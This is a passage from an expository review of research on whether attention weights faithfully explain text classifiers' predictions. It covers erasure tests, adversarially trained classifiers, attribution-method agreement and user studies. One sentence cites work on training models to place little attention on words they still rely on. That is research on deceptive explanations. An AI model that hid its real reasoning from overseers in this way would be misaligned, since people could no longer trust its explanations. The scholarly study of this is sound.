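| Dataset | Recurrent | Convolutional | No encoder |
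|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.3 / 13.8 | 7.2 / 20.4 | 6.5 / 21.2 |
| IMDB | 14.6 / 18.5 | 17.5 / 27.2 | 27.9 / 36.8 |
| Amazon | 7.9 / 11.4 | 8.1 / 35.4 | 27.3 / 39.7 |
| Yelp | 8.3 / 11.0 | 12.9 / 21.7 | 15.5 / 28.6 |

On Amazon reviews, replacing the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one tripled the second number and left the first almost unchanged. Single words became more decisive, but the most attended word was no more likely to be one of them. Without an encoder, random orders also changed the label sooner in most cases than they did with one, which Serrano and Smith take as a sign that the decisions were more brittle. So part of the difference between encoders is that some classifiers' decisions are easier to change.

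In the full rankings, attention did better in the models without an encoder. Attention order needed about as few erasures as gradient order, or fewer, although ordering by the product of the two often needed fewer still. These models were also less accurate. Leaving out the encoder lowered the flat design's accuracy by between 3.2 percentage points on Yahoo Answers and 6.4 on Amazon.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, repeated both tests on five datasets that Jain and Wallace had also used. They deleted words from the text, so the encoder had to process the shortened document. This is a stricter test than erasing weights, because it tests the words that a heat-map shades. The table gives averages over the datasets for their ordinary classifiers. LSTM and GRU are recurrent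 encoders, CNN is convolutional, MLP is a simple non-recurrent network, and BERT is a pretrained transformer with an attention layer added on top.

| Encoder | Label changes after deleting the top word: attention / product | Fraction of words deleted before the label changes: attention / product |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% / 5.7% | 0.59 / 0.52 |
| LSTM | 6.2% / 8.3% | 0.56 / 0.44 |
| GRU | 6.2% / 8.3% | 0.57 / 0.43 |
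| CNN | 9.3% / 13.9% | 0.45 / 0.27 |
| MLP | 8.0% / 13.7% | 0.41 / 0.17 |

Encoders that mix less information again needed fewer deletions, and the product again needed fewer than attention alone in every row. The MLP results favour attention less than those for Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder. Ranking by the gradient alone required deleting 0.21 of the words, about half as many as attention order did. This may be partly because half of Chrysostomou and Aletras's classifiers used dot-product attention. Across all encoders, attention order required deleting 0.60 of the words with dot-product scores and 0.44 with the additive scores that Serrano and Smith used.

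### When one cue is as good as another

If the label stays the same after an erasure, that is only weak evidence against attention, because the remaining text may be enough to determine the label. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sports in which several sentences reveal the topic, and any one of them is enough to classify it. Suppose that three sentences each contribute 3 to the correct label. Their weighted average is 3 whatever their weights, and it is still 3 after erasing any one or two of them. A heat-map that highlights one of these sentences therefore identifies real evidence, even though erasing that sentence doesn't change the prediction.

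Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether removing some other item would have changed the label. In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) tried every single-word deletion on a small transformer that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting the most attended word changed the answer in 34% of sentence pairs, against 5–6% for a random word. But in 45% of pairs, no single deletion changed the answer, so no word could have passed the test. Attention failed to pick out a decisive word only in the remaining 21%, where deleting another word would have changed the answer but deleting the most attended one did not. The pairs have a median length of only 23 tokens. Long reviews probably contain more duplicate evidence, so the proportions may be quite different there.

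Redundancy affects the ranking test differently. Every ranking faces the same duplicates, so they can explain why labels change late in any order, but not by themselves why labels change later in attention order than in gradient order. This may happen because attention concentrates on one of three equivalent sentences and gives the other two little weight, so erasing in attention order reaches them late. The gradient would rank all three equally high because they contribute equally. The heat-map would then correctly show that the highlighted sentence matters, but would misleadingly show the other two as hardly mattering.

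The same difficulty affects ROAR, a test in which researchers mask the words that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure its performance. If performance stays high, the explanation may have picked the wrong words, or the model may have learned from redundant ones. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the test cannot distinguish these cases, and that it evaluates the retrained model rather than the one people use. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) proposes recomputing the importance scores after each round of masking. A faithful method should then quickly rank the redundant words as important, so that the next round masks them too. Retraining after each word would take too much computation, so each round masks a proportion of the words, and some redundancy can remain.

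### A noisy predictor

In their abstract, Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of items and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". This fits their results, in which the most attended item matters more than a random one in most documents, but attention often fails to identify the smallest set of items that would change the label. They go further in the paper's last sentence, writing that attention, as an importance ranking, "fails to explain model decisions". This is too strong for their models without an encoder, where attention order did about as well as gradient order.

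Serrano and Smith also acknowledge that their definition of importance is strict, because it considers only the classifier's chosen label. Attention weights might instead mark the items that push hardest towards any label. In the four-sentence example, the first two sentences lowered the probability from 0.92 to 0.60, yet the ranking test counts their high weights against attention. Serrano and Smith saw no easy way to test the looser definition, since it would require comparing an item's importance across several labels without decision flips as a guide.

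Decision flips are also of little use for translation or language modelling, which have so many possible outputs that almost any change would alter the result. All 24 classifiers computed attention in the same additive way, and only the last attention layer was tested. Serrano and Smith warn that self-attention, multiple heads and the lower layers of large models could behave differently.

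## Are the contradictory examples a fair test?

Jain and Wallace directly set the attention weights in the heat-map that highlights "was" instead of "waste". No classifier produced those weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this is not a fair test of attention. They also object to Jain and Wallace's conclusion, because an explanation can be good even if another one exists.

### The two objections

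Training adjusts the parameters that compute the attention weights together with the encoder and the output layer. Readers take a heat-map of these weights as an explanation because the classifier learned to attend to the highlighted words. Once the weights are overwritten, they no longer reflect what the classifier learned. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each document, which leaves open whether any single set of parameters could produce them all. Ju and colleagues (2021), cited by Bibal and colleagues, go further and argue that a model with overwritten weights is no longer a trained model and that the manipulation is therefore meaningless.

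Overwriting the weights does show whether the review would have got the same output with less weight on "waste", so calling the test "meaningless" goes too far. The objection is stronger against Jain and Wallace's next step, which treats the second heat-map as an equally good account of the prediction. The classifier itself put most of its weight on "waste", and it might never put that much on "was".

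Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) approach the same problem from the philosophy of science in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. They apply an account of causation in which an experiment supports a causal claim only if the intervention is "surgical", meaning that it affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain what a model does. As Bibal and colleagues summarize the argument, nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. If they are right, the experiments that overwrite weights cannot support causal claims about attention, and a reader cannot conclude that the review came out negative because "waste" was dark. Their view still allows for non-causal explanations.

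The second objection concerns exclusivity. Jain and Wallace require that a prediction have one correct explanation, or a few closely related ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one, but they say this depends on how "explanation" is defined. If an explanation is a plausible story about the prediction, a second story does not make the first one false. If it has to identify the words responsible for the prediction, as Jain and Wallace use the term, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept exclusivity as a well-defined requirement. They agree that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, its attention weights do not show how it gets from the input to the output.

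Testing the first objection therefore requires training a complete classifier that attends to different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran this test and three others on six of Jain and Wallace's two-label datasets, using the same BiLSTM encoder and additive attention.

### Classifiers that do not need attention

For the first test, they trained a second classifier whose attention weights were fixed to be equal for every word. They compared the two classifiers' F1 scores on the positive label. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive documents that the classifier labels positive) into one number between 0 and 1.

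| Dataset | F1, learned attention | F1, uniform attention | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Learned attention makes a clear difference on the diabetes dataset and almost none on the news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and that shuffled or adversarial weights prove nothing about attention on datasets where it isn't needed. They dropped the two news datasets from the remaining tests and kept SST as a borderline case.

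This is a sensible way to choose datasets, but it doesn't fully answer Jain and Wallace. The success of a classifier with uniform weights doesn't show that a different classifier with learned weights doesn't depend on them. *Staying True to Your Word* found that permuting an ordinary classifier's attention weights substantially lowered its performance on 20 Newsgroups, where attention seems unnecessary. Someone who has trained a classifier with attention on such data still needs to know whether its heat-maps are faithful.

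### How much heat-maps vary without an adversary

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs of the same procedure give different classifiers. Jain and Wallace did not measure how much the heat-maps differ between such runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight classifiers from different random seeds and measured how far their attention weights diverged from those of the original classifier.

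The weights changed surprisingly little from seed to seed on SST, but varied widely on discharge summaries without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore find it less impressive that Jain and Wallace's search also produced very different weights for these summaries.

But the variation is also a reason to doubt the heat-maps. In their conference slides, Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves list it as a warning sign if trained models can differ in their attention while giving similar predictions. Each heat-map might still be faithful to its own classifier if the classifiers work differently. Even so, a hospital that retrained its classifier could get the same negative result for a patient but see different words darkened in the heat-map. For these summaries, the variation between seeds weakens Jain and Wallace's experiment but supports their advice not to rely on the heat-map.

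### Training a complete adversary

The most direct test of the first objection was to train a new classifier that imitates the predictions of the original one but attends to different words. Its encoder, attention parameters and output layer all belong to one model, which has to work for every document. For each document, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

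where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original, or base, classifier. The first term, the total variation distance, penalises the adversary for changing the prediction. The second rewards it for moving its attention weights away from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. At $\lambda = 0.0008$, an increase of 1 in the Kullback–Leibler divergence is worth a change of 0.0008 in the predicted probability. At $\lambda = 0$, the new classifier only imitates the predictions, so it shows how much the weights differ when nothing pushes them apart.

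For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose attention had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original of more than 0.4. The maximum possible divergence is about 0.69.

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Change in output: imitation only / adversary | Divergence of attention: imitation only / adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.012 / 0.015 | 0.098 / 0.409 |
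| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.008 / 0.017 | 0.056 / 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.032 / 0.036 | 0.075 / 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.011 / 0.014 | 0.043 / 0.405 |

The adversaries classify about as well as the originals, with very different heat-maps. Their outputs differ from the originals by more than the 0.01 that Jain and Wallace allowed, but most of that difference also appears in the classifiers that only imitated the predictions. (Anemia is the exception, where it doubles.)

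A larger $\lambda$ pushes the heat-maps further apart, but its effect on F1 differs between the datasets. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the IMDb adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 and still had an F1 of 0.905. The diabetes adversary reached 0.646, but its F1 fell to 0.690, slightly below that of the classifier with uniform weights. So attention is harder to redirect without lowering F1 where it contributes most to the classifier's performance.

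Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the change in output against the divergence in attention weights. If the output changes as soon as the weights start to move, attention is hard to manipulate. Most of their curves stayed low at first, which they say supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. Summaries labelled positive for diabetes came closest to showing an immediate change in output, consistent with the exception Jain and Wallace had found.

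Still, the document-by-document search exaggerated the effect, because it made the attention weights diverge more for a given change in output than any trained adversary did. In an IMDb review praising "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary kept the weights of several words above 0.1. Both left the predicted probability of "positive" above 0.998.

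Adversaries may be harder to train for other tasks. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, trained the same kind of adversary on seven classification datasets and again preserved accuracy, but they could not get it to produce different attention weights for question answering or natural language inference. This is a reason not to extend the result for film reviews to every task, although one failed attempt does not show that no adversary exists.

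### Attention weights as guides for a simpler network

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether attention weights are useful outside the classifier that produced them. They used Jain and Wallace's averaging classifier, a simple network that processes each word separately from its neighbours. They fixed the network's attention weights in advance for every document, in both training and testing. If the weights pick out informative words, the network should classify well with them. The table gives its F1 with four kinds of weights.

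| Weights used as guides | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network scored higher with the original attention weights than with weights it learned itself, although the gain was small except on the diabetes dataset. With the adversary's weights, it did much worse on three of the four datasets. Its F1 on IMDb was 0.700 with those weights, compared with 0.67 for a classifier that calls every review positive.

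The adversaries in this test used $\lambda = 0.001$, so their attention was further from the original than in the previous table. The diabetes adversary had already lost accuracy, which may partly explain its poor score as a guide. The IMDb adversary had not lost accuracy, so its low score must have another cause.

On the Anemia dataset, unlike the others, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that positive examples outnumber negative ones in this dataset and tend to contain a few telling words, which are hard for an adversary to avoid. The adversary's attention also stayed somewhat closer to the original, with a divergence of 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That difference is small, so the telling words probably explain more of the result.

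Wiegreffe and Pinter take these results as evidence that trained attention captures something meaningful about the relation between words and labels. That seems right, though the weights come from a BiLSTM that has read the whole document, so they may pass some context on to the simple network. Drawing a conclusion about faithfulness is harder. Suppose the adversary's encoder carries the evidence from "waste" to the hidden state at "was", and its attention goes there. These weights would correctly show which hidden state the adversary uses, but they would be useless to a network that sees only the word "was". The test therefore shows that the original weights tend to fall on words that are informative by themselves, but the BiLSTM may have used those words in some other way.

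Wen and colleagues found signs that adversaries do work like this. They estimated the *mutual information* between hidden states and the output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They put the most attended hidden state of every test document in one group, the second most attended in another, and so on. Then they checked whether the groups with more attention were also more informative. The rank correlation, a version of Kendall's tau that gives more importance to the top ranks, averaged 0.92 across their tasks for a BiLSTM with additive attention. For the adversaries, it was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower.

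So even an adversary's attention tends to follow the informative hidden states. This supports attention as a guide to hidden states, at least on average over many documents, but it doesn't validate the heat-map, which shades words. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not connect the output to the input words.

### What each side can still claim

Jain and Wallace's central finding holds despite the first objection. Very different heat-maps can accompany nearly the same predictions, even when a complete trained classifier has to produce the heat-maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model connects its input to its output.

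Wiegreffe and Pinter can claim, against Jain and Wallace, that the original weights are not arbitrary and that the case for attention as an explanation depends on the dataset. In a later account for general readers, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they caution against any general verdict on attention and recommend running their tests on the model and task in question. A diabetes classifier relies on its attention weights, and those behind its positive predictions are hard to manipulate. The case for the heat-map is weaker on film reviews, where an adversarial model can give high weight to quite different words without losing accuracy.

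Neither side has shown whether the original heat-map was faithful to the original classifier. The trained adversary is a different model and may arrive at the same label in a different way. It is evidence against the original heat-map only if we assume that models with the same predictions work in the same way. According to Bibal and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg trace much of the dispute to such assumptions: Jain and Wallace compare explanations of similar decisions by one model, while Wiegreffe and Pinter compare whole models.

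The adversaries do show that a heat-map can look sensible without showing which words the model relies on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues later trained models to put little attention on words they still rely on.

### Whether attribution methods should agree

Jain and Wallace's other main argument was that attention weights correlate poorly with gradient and leave-one-out measures of feature importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this argument, but others have since questioned whether agreement between methods is a sound criterion.

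Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five attribution methods. These were LIME, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one), DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input), and two approximations of SHAP based on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They used two models, a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and a small pretrained transformer called DistilBERT. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention weights of all layers into one score per word. Two of the datasets, IMDb and SST-2, contain single texts. The other three contain pairs, and the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other (MNLI and SNLI) or whether two questions are duplicates (Quora).

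The table shows the range of the mean Kendall's tau. The columns for the other methods leave out the two pairs in which one method is based on the other.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention with other methods | BiLSTM: other methods with each other | DistilBERT: attention with other methods | DistilBERT: other methods with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.20–0.25 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.13–0.25 | 0.07–0.14 |
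| SST-2 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.44–0.87 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.04–0.29 |
| MNLI | 0.20–0.25 | 0.23–0.50 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.12–0.23 |
| Quora | 0.01–0.10 | 0.17–0.32 | 0.05–0.23 | 0.00–0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.22–0.32 | 0.16–0.27 | 0.14–0.22 | 0.06–0.15 |

For a BiLSTM on single texts, Jain and Wallace's result holds up: the attribution methods agree fairly well with each other and less well with attention. With DistilBERT, we can infer little about attention from its low correlation with the other methods, because they barely agree among themselves. On film reviews, attention agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another, or better. Even the two approximations of SHAP, which aim at the same quantity, had a tau of only 0.04 on SST-2.

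Neely and colleagues give two further reasons to abandon the criterion. First, methods that highlight roughly the same words can still have uncorrelated rankings. In one sentence from SST-2, almost all the methods highlighted "technically", yet their average tau was 0.01. Second, using the criterion means assuming that there is one ideal ranking. Chaszczewicz (2023) states a weaker version of this assumption in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, that one of the methods is nearly ideal.

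In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) accept the complaint about rankings but want to keep the criterion. They illustrate the problem with a seven-word sentence scored by two methods. Both methods give "great" a very high score and the other six words scores between 0.01 and 0.06, but they rank those six in opposite orders. Of the 21 pairs of words, the 6 that include "great" are in the same order and the other 15 are reversed, so Kendall's tau is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99. The two heat-maps would look practically the same to a reader, so Pearson's correlation is the better measure here.

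It does not remove the disagreement, though. For DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on IMDb, Jukić and colleagues found that switching from tau to Pearson's correlation raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.60 with a BiLSTM, but only from 0.13 to 0.27 with DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson's correlation and report results similar to those with tau. Agreement also differs between the studies. For the same two methods, dataset and type of BiLSTM, Neely and colleagues found a tau of 0.73, compared with 0.28 in Jukić and colleagues' study.

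Agreement between methods also varies with the task. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compares explanation methods on text summarisation, attention and DeepLIFT had the highest rank agreement of any pair, at 0.75.

A more basic disagreement is whether a trained model's decision has only one true importance ranking. Jukić and colleagues hold that it does, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt this, and a simple case supports them. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "awful" or "waste", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both words, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, the same as "the". The Shapley value gives each of them 0.5. Both scores are correct, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single word, while the Shapley value divides the credit for the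 output among the words.

Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Their disagreement is informative if they are meant to answer the same question, or if several different methods agree with each other but not with attention, as with the BiLSTM on film reviews. Even then the evidence is indirect, and erasing words is a more direct test of a heat-map.

### How readers use heat-maps

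Neely and colleagues suggest checking instead whether explanations match human intuition for the use at hand. That would measure plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human judgement to assess faithfulness. But plausibility matters in its own right if attention is only supposed to help people work with a classifier, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say Jain and Wallace's results don't affect that use.

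The earlier evidence is mixed. Bibal and colleagues describe a study by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) in which people judged whether the three most attended words in each of 200 samples were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely with one another, which suggests that highly attended words can form a plausible explanation. Sen and colleagues (2020) asked people to highlight the important words and found that the attention of recurrent classifiers matched people's choices fairly well. But Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found that LSTM classifiers placed a significant share of attention weight on punctuation in several datasets.

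These studies compare attention with human judgement, but they don't show whether a heat-map helps anyone do a job. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having five medical experts from different specialties sort research articles by type of evidence, such as systematic reviews and randomised trials. Each expert labelled 200 articles, for 1,000 records in total. They worked in Epistemonikos, a database many physicians already use, with an added display of the predicted label and its probability.

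The predictions came from XLNet, a transformer with an average F1 of 0.97 on the test articles. The researchers took the attention weights from its last layer, averaged them over the heads, and showed them on the abstract as a coloured background, as darker or lighter text, or as a bar under each word. A fourth version showed plain text. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the predicted probability had been. In a second phase, they could choose their preferred display or switch it off.

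The experts did not find the highlighted words very helpful. Mean ratings for the words peaked at around 3, and most were lower, while the predicted probability averaged above 4 for every type of article. For systematic reviews, the highlighted words averaged 2.58 with a coloured background and 1.75 with bars. Bars scored lowest for the other types too, although design principles favour them because people can compare lengths more precisely than shades.

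The experts also filled in a standard questionnaire about workload. Mean mental demand was lowest with the coloured background, at 37.2, compared with 46.1 for plain text and 48.5 for bars. But they felt least frustrated with plain text and thought they had performed best with it. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this may be because the experts were used to it. The standard deviations were large, often above 20 points, so these differences could easily be due to variation between individuals.

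The study had only five participants, all from one field, so it cannot settle how useful heat-maps are. It also used only one way of reducing a transformer's many attention weights to a single shade per word, and another might have produced more helpful displays. The main results are the experts' views of how helpful the displays were, which don't show whether highlighting made anyone faster or more accurate. Still, the experts rated the coloured background and the bars quite differently, even though both show the same kind of weights. A high rating may therefore depend more on how a heat-map is drawn than on the classifier.

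## Why do attention and importance come apart, and can training bring them together?

In the simple classifier, the output score $z$ is the sum of the contributions $c_t$, each multiplied by its attention weight:

$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t, \qquad c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The label is positive when the score $z$ is above zero. The contribution $c_t$ is the score that the classifier would give if all its attention fell on position $t$. If the output layer adds a constant, the constant can be included in every contribution, because the weights add up to 1. Each position's share of the score is its attention weight times its contribution, but a heat map shows only the weight.

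Suppose that a text has three words with these values:

| Word | Attention weight $\alpha_t$ | Contribution $c_t$ | Share of the score $\alpha_t c_t$ | Score after erasing the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 2.5 |
| Second | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | −0.29 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

The score is −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the label is positive with a probability of 0.67. The word with the most attention counts against this label. Erasing it and renormalising the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25 raises the score to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92. The second word has half as much attention, but erasing it changes the label.

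The formula for erasing item $i$ has the same form for the score as for the average of the hidden states:

$$z' - z = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(z - c_i)$$

The score $z'$ after the erasure is higher if the item's contribution was below the original score, and lower if it was above.

A classifier with more than two labels computes a separate score for each label. Each word's contribution differs from label to label, but its attention weight stays the same. A heat-map of attention weights would therefore look the same whether it was meant to explain why a news story was labelled "sport" or why it was not labelled "business".

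### Attention, gradients and LIME in one model

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives how attention relates to two attribution methods in a small classifier with a single attention layer. The classifier averages the outputs of several heads, but the formulas are easier to read for one head. The model multiplies each word's vector $e_t$ by one learned matrix, $W_k$, to help determine the word's attention weight, and by another, $W_v$, to get the vector that enters the weighted average. The output layer $W_\ell$ then turns the average into a score, so the contribution of position $t$ is $c_t = W_\ell W_v e_t$.

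The gradient of the score with respect to a word's vector is

$$\nabla_{e_t} z = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{c_t - z}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right]$$

where $q$ is the query and $d$ its number of entries. Changing a word's vector changes its contribution, which gives the first term, and its attention weight, which gives the second. The attention weight multiplies both terms. Lopardo and colleagues note that this can explain some of the correlation between attention and gradients, although it may not hold in deeper models.

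Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, which removes the second term. Multiplying the remaining term by the word's vector gives $\alpha_t c_t$, the word's share of the score. In this model, their gradient score would therefore be the size of that share, and it would rank words differently from attention only because the contributions $c_t$ vary in size.

LIME leads to a similar expression. It replaces removed words with a token for unknown words, and for a word that occurs once, its score is approximately

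$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t c_t - \alpha'_t c'_t\right)$$

The second product is the share that position $t$ would have in a document of only unknown-word tokens. The derivation assumes long documents without repeated words, but the formula matched LIME's output well on documents of a few dozen tokens.

Gradients and LIME both take the output layer into account, which attention weights alone can't do. If $W_\ell W_v e_t$ is zero, for example, the word adds nothing to the score even if it gets most of the attention. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that both methods offer more useful insights than attention weights. In their model, however, anyone with access to the classifier could compute $\alpha_t c_t$ directly, without either method.

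Their model has no encoder that mixes information between words, so each contribution belongs to a single word, but attention and importance can still differ. This may be why attention and gradients agreed only imperfectly in Jain and Wallace's averaging classifier, which doesn't mix words either.

### The missing sign

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often the most attended word counts against the predicted label. Their test removes the word with the largest score and checks whether the probability of the label falls. Because attention weights are never negative, the test treats the most attended word as support for the label and counts a violation if removing it raises the probability. They removed words in three ways (deleting the word, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with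 a mask token) and averaged the results.

They tested LSTM and convolutional classifiers on text, as well as models that answer questions about images. The table gives the proportion of cases with a violation. Here the gradient is with respect to the attention weights, as in Serrano and Smith's experiments.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
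| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In more than a quarter of cases, removing the most attended item made the model more confident. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention weights having no sign, and the second row partly supports them. Multiplying by the sign doesn't change which word ranks highest and only predicts the direction of its effect, but it removes about half of the violations on Yelp.

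But the scores in the third row have no sign either, and their violation rates are as low or lower. Multiplying by the size of the gradient must help by ranking a different word first. So attention often also picks a word with little influence, and removing such a word may raise or lower the probability slightly.

The figure in the first row may also be higher than the true share of heat-maps whose darkest word opposes the label. Under the erasure formula, if a word contributes 1 and the score is 2, removing the word raises the score even though the word favours the label. The test would count this as a violation, but the word is only weaker evidence for the label than the rest of the text.

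Liu and colleagues also found that the usual measures of faithfulness gave almost the same scores to explanations with many violations as to those with few. These measures remove many words at once, which probably obscures the effect of the top word. On Yelp and SST, violations became more frequent for almost every explanation method as the models gained layers.

If the output layer is linear, one can restore the sign without training by shading each position according to $\alpha_t c_t$, with one colour for evidence supporting the label and another for evidence against it. This display would show each hidden state's contribution exactly, but it would still mislead readers about the words if the encoder has moved information between them.

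### Evidence at the wrong word

Suppose a classifier reads "it was awful" and only "awful" provides evidence, worth −6. The encoder copies two thirds of this evidence into each of the hidden states at "it" and "was", so the three contributions before weighting are −4, −4 and −6. If the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is −2.4 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −4.2.

All of this score comes from "awful", which has an attention weight of only 0.1. Its real weight is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 = 0.7. If $m_{tj}$ is the fraction of word $j$'s evidence that reaches position $t$, the real weight of word $j$ is $\sum_t \alpha_t m_{tj}$. Shading by $\alpha_t c_t$ doesn't help, since it makes "it" the darkest word. A real LSTM doesn't combine words linearly like this, so we can't correct its heat-map with a table of fractions.

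In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder looked for such copying by passing each hidden state through the output layer by itself. This gives the prediction the classifier would make with all its attention on that position. If each hidden state mainly represented its own word, neutral words should give a probability near 0.5. In an example from SST, most words instead gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. Training does not push the hidden states of neutral words to stay neutral, because it rewards only correct labels.

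Adding LSTM layers allows more mixing and made the attention weights matter less. On film reviews, randomly permuting the weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, while F1 with the original weights stayed at about 88. The other three datasets in this comparison showed the same pattern. Tutek and Šnajder call these experiments preliminary.

They then tried to keep each hidden state closer to its own word. The most direct change, which they call tying, adds a penalty to the training objective:

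$$\frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

The penalty grows with the distance between a hidden state and the vector of its word, and $\delta$ sets the penalty's strength. Another change trains the encoder on a second task, predicting randomly masked words from their context. Of two simpler designs, one appends the word's vector to its hidden state and the other adds the two together.

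The table compares the ordinary classifier with versions trained with each of the two objectives. All use additive attention. Each cell gives the values in the order ordinary / tying / masked words. The last column is the average probability when each hidden state makes the prediction alone.

| Dataset | F1 | Loss of F1 after permuting attention | Probability from one hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
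| SST | 84.2 / 83.5 / 82.8 | 5.0 / 18.0 / 15.6 | 0.71 / 0.59 / 0.63 |
| AG News | 95.9 / 95.0 / 95.2 | 3.9 / 14.6 / 6.6 | 0.89 / 0.62 / 0.70 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 / 91.4 / 91.5 | 14.1 / 43.2 / 66.0 | 0.81 / 0.58 / 0.51 |
| IMDb | 88.3 / 87.1 / 87.5 | 13.4 / 43.3 / 26.5 | 0.63 / 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Anemia | 92.4 / 91.3 / 89.7 | 22.4 / 27.6 / 37.7 | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.52 |

Both objectives made the classifiers depend more on their attention weights and lowered F1 by at most 2.7 points. The average hidden state also became more neutral, which is consistent with less evidence spreading to irrelevant words.

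Simply including the word's vector worked less well. Appending it barely changed the loss from permuting on SST, which was 4.7 points. Adding it to the hidden state more than doubled the mutual information between words and hidden states on SST, from 2.3 to 5.1, but the average probability from one hidden state fell only from 0.71 to 0.69. So a hidden state can preserve its own word and still contain evidence from other words. The masked-word task has a related weakness, because the encoder must mix information to predict a missing word from its context.

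The larger losses in the table are hard to interpret as gains in faithfulness. When neutral words have hidden states near the decision boundary, moving attention to them leaves the output near the boundary too. A small bias can then give many documents the same label and sharply lower F1. Such a drop shows that the classifier depends on its attention weights, but not that they fall on the right words. Tutek and Šnajder recommend testing on texts where people have marked the relevant words, and say that their methods are "by no means foolproof".

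### Scaling attention by word

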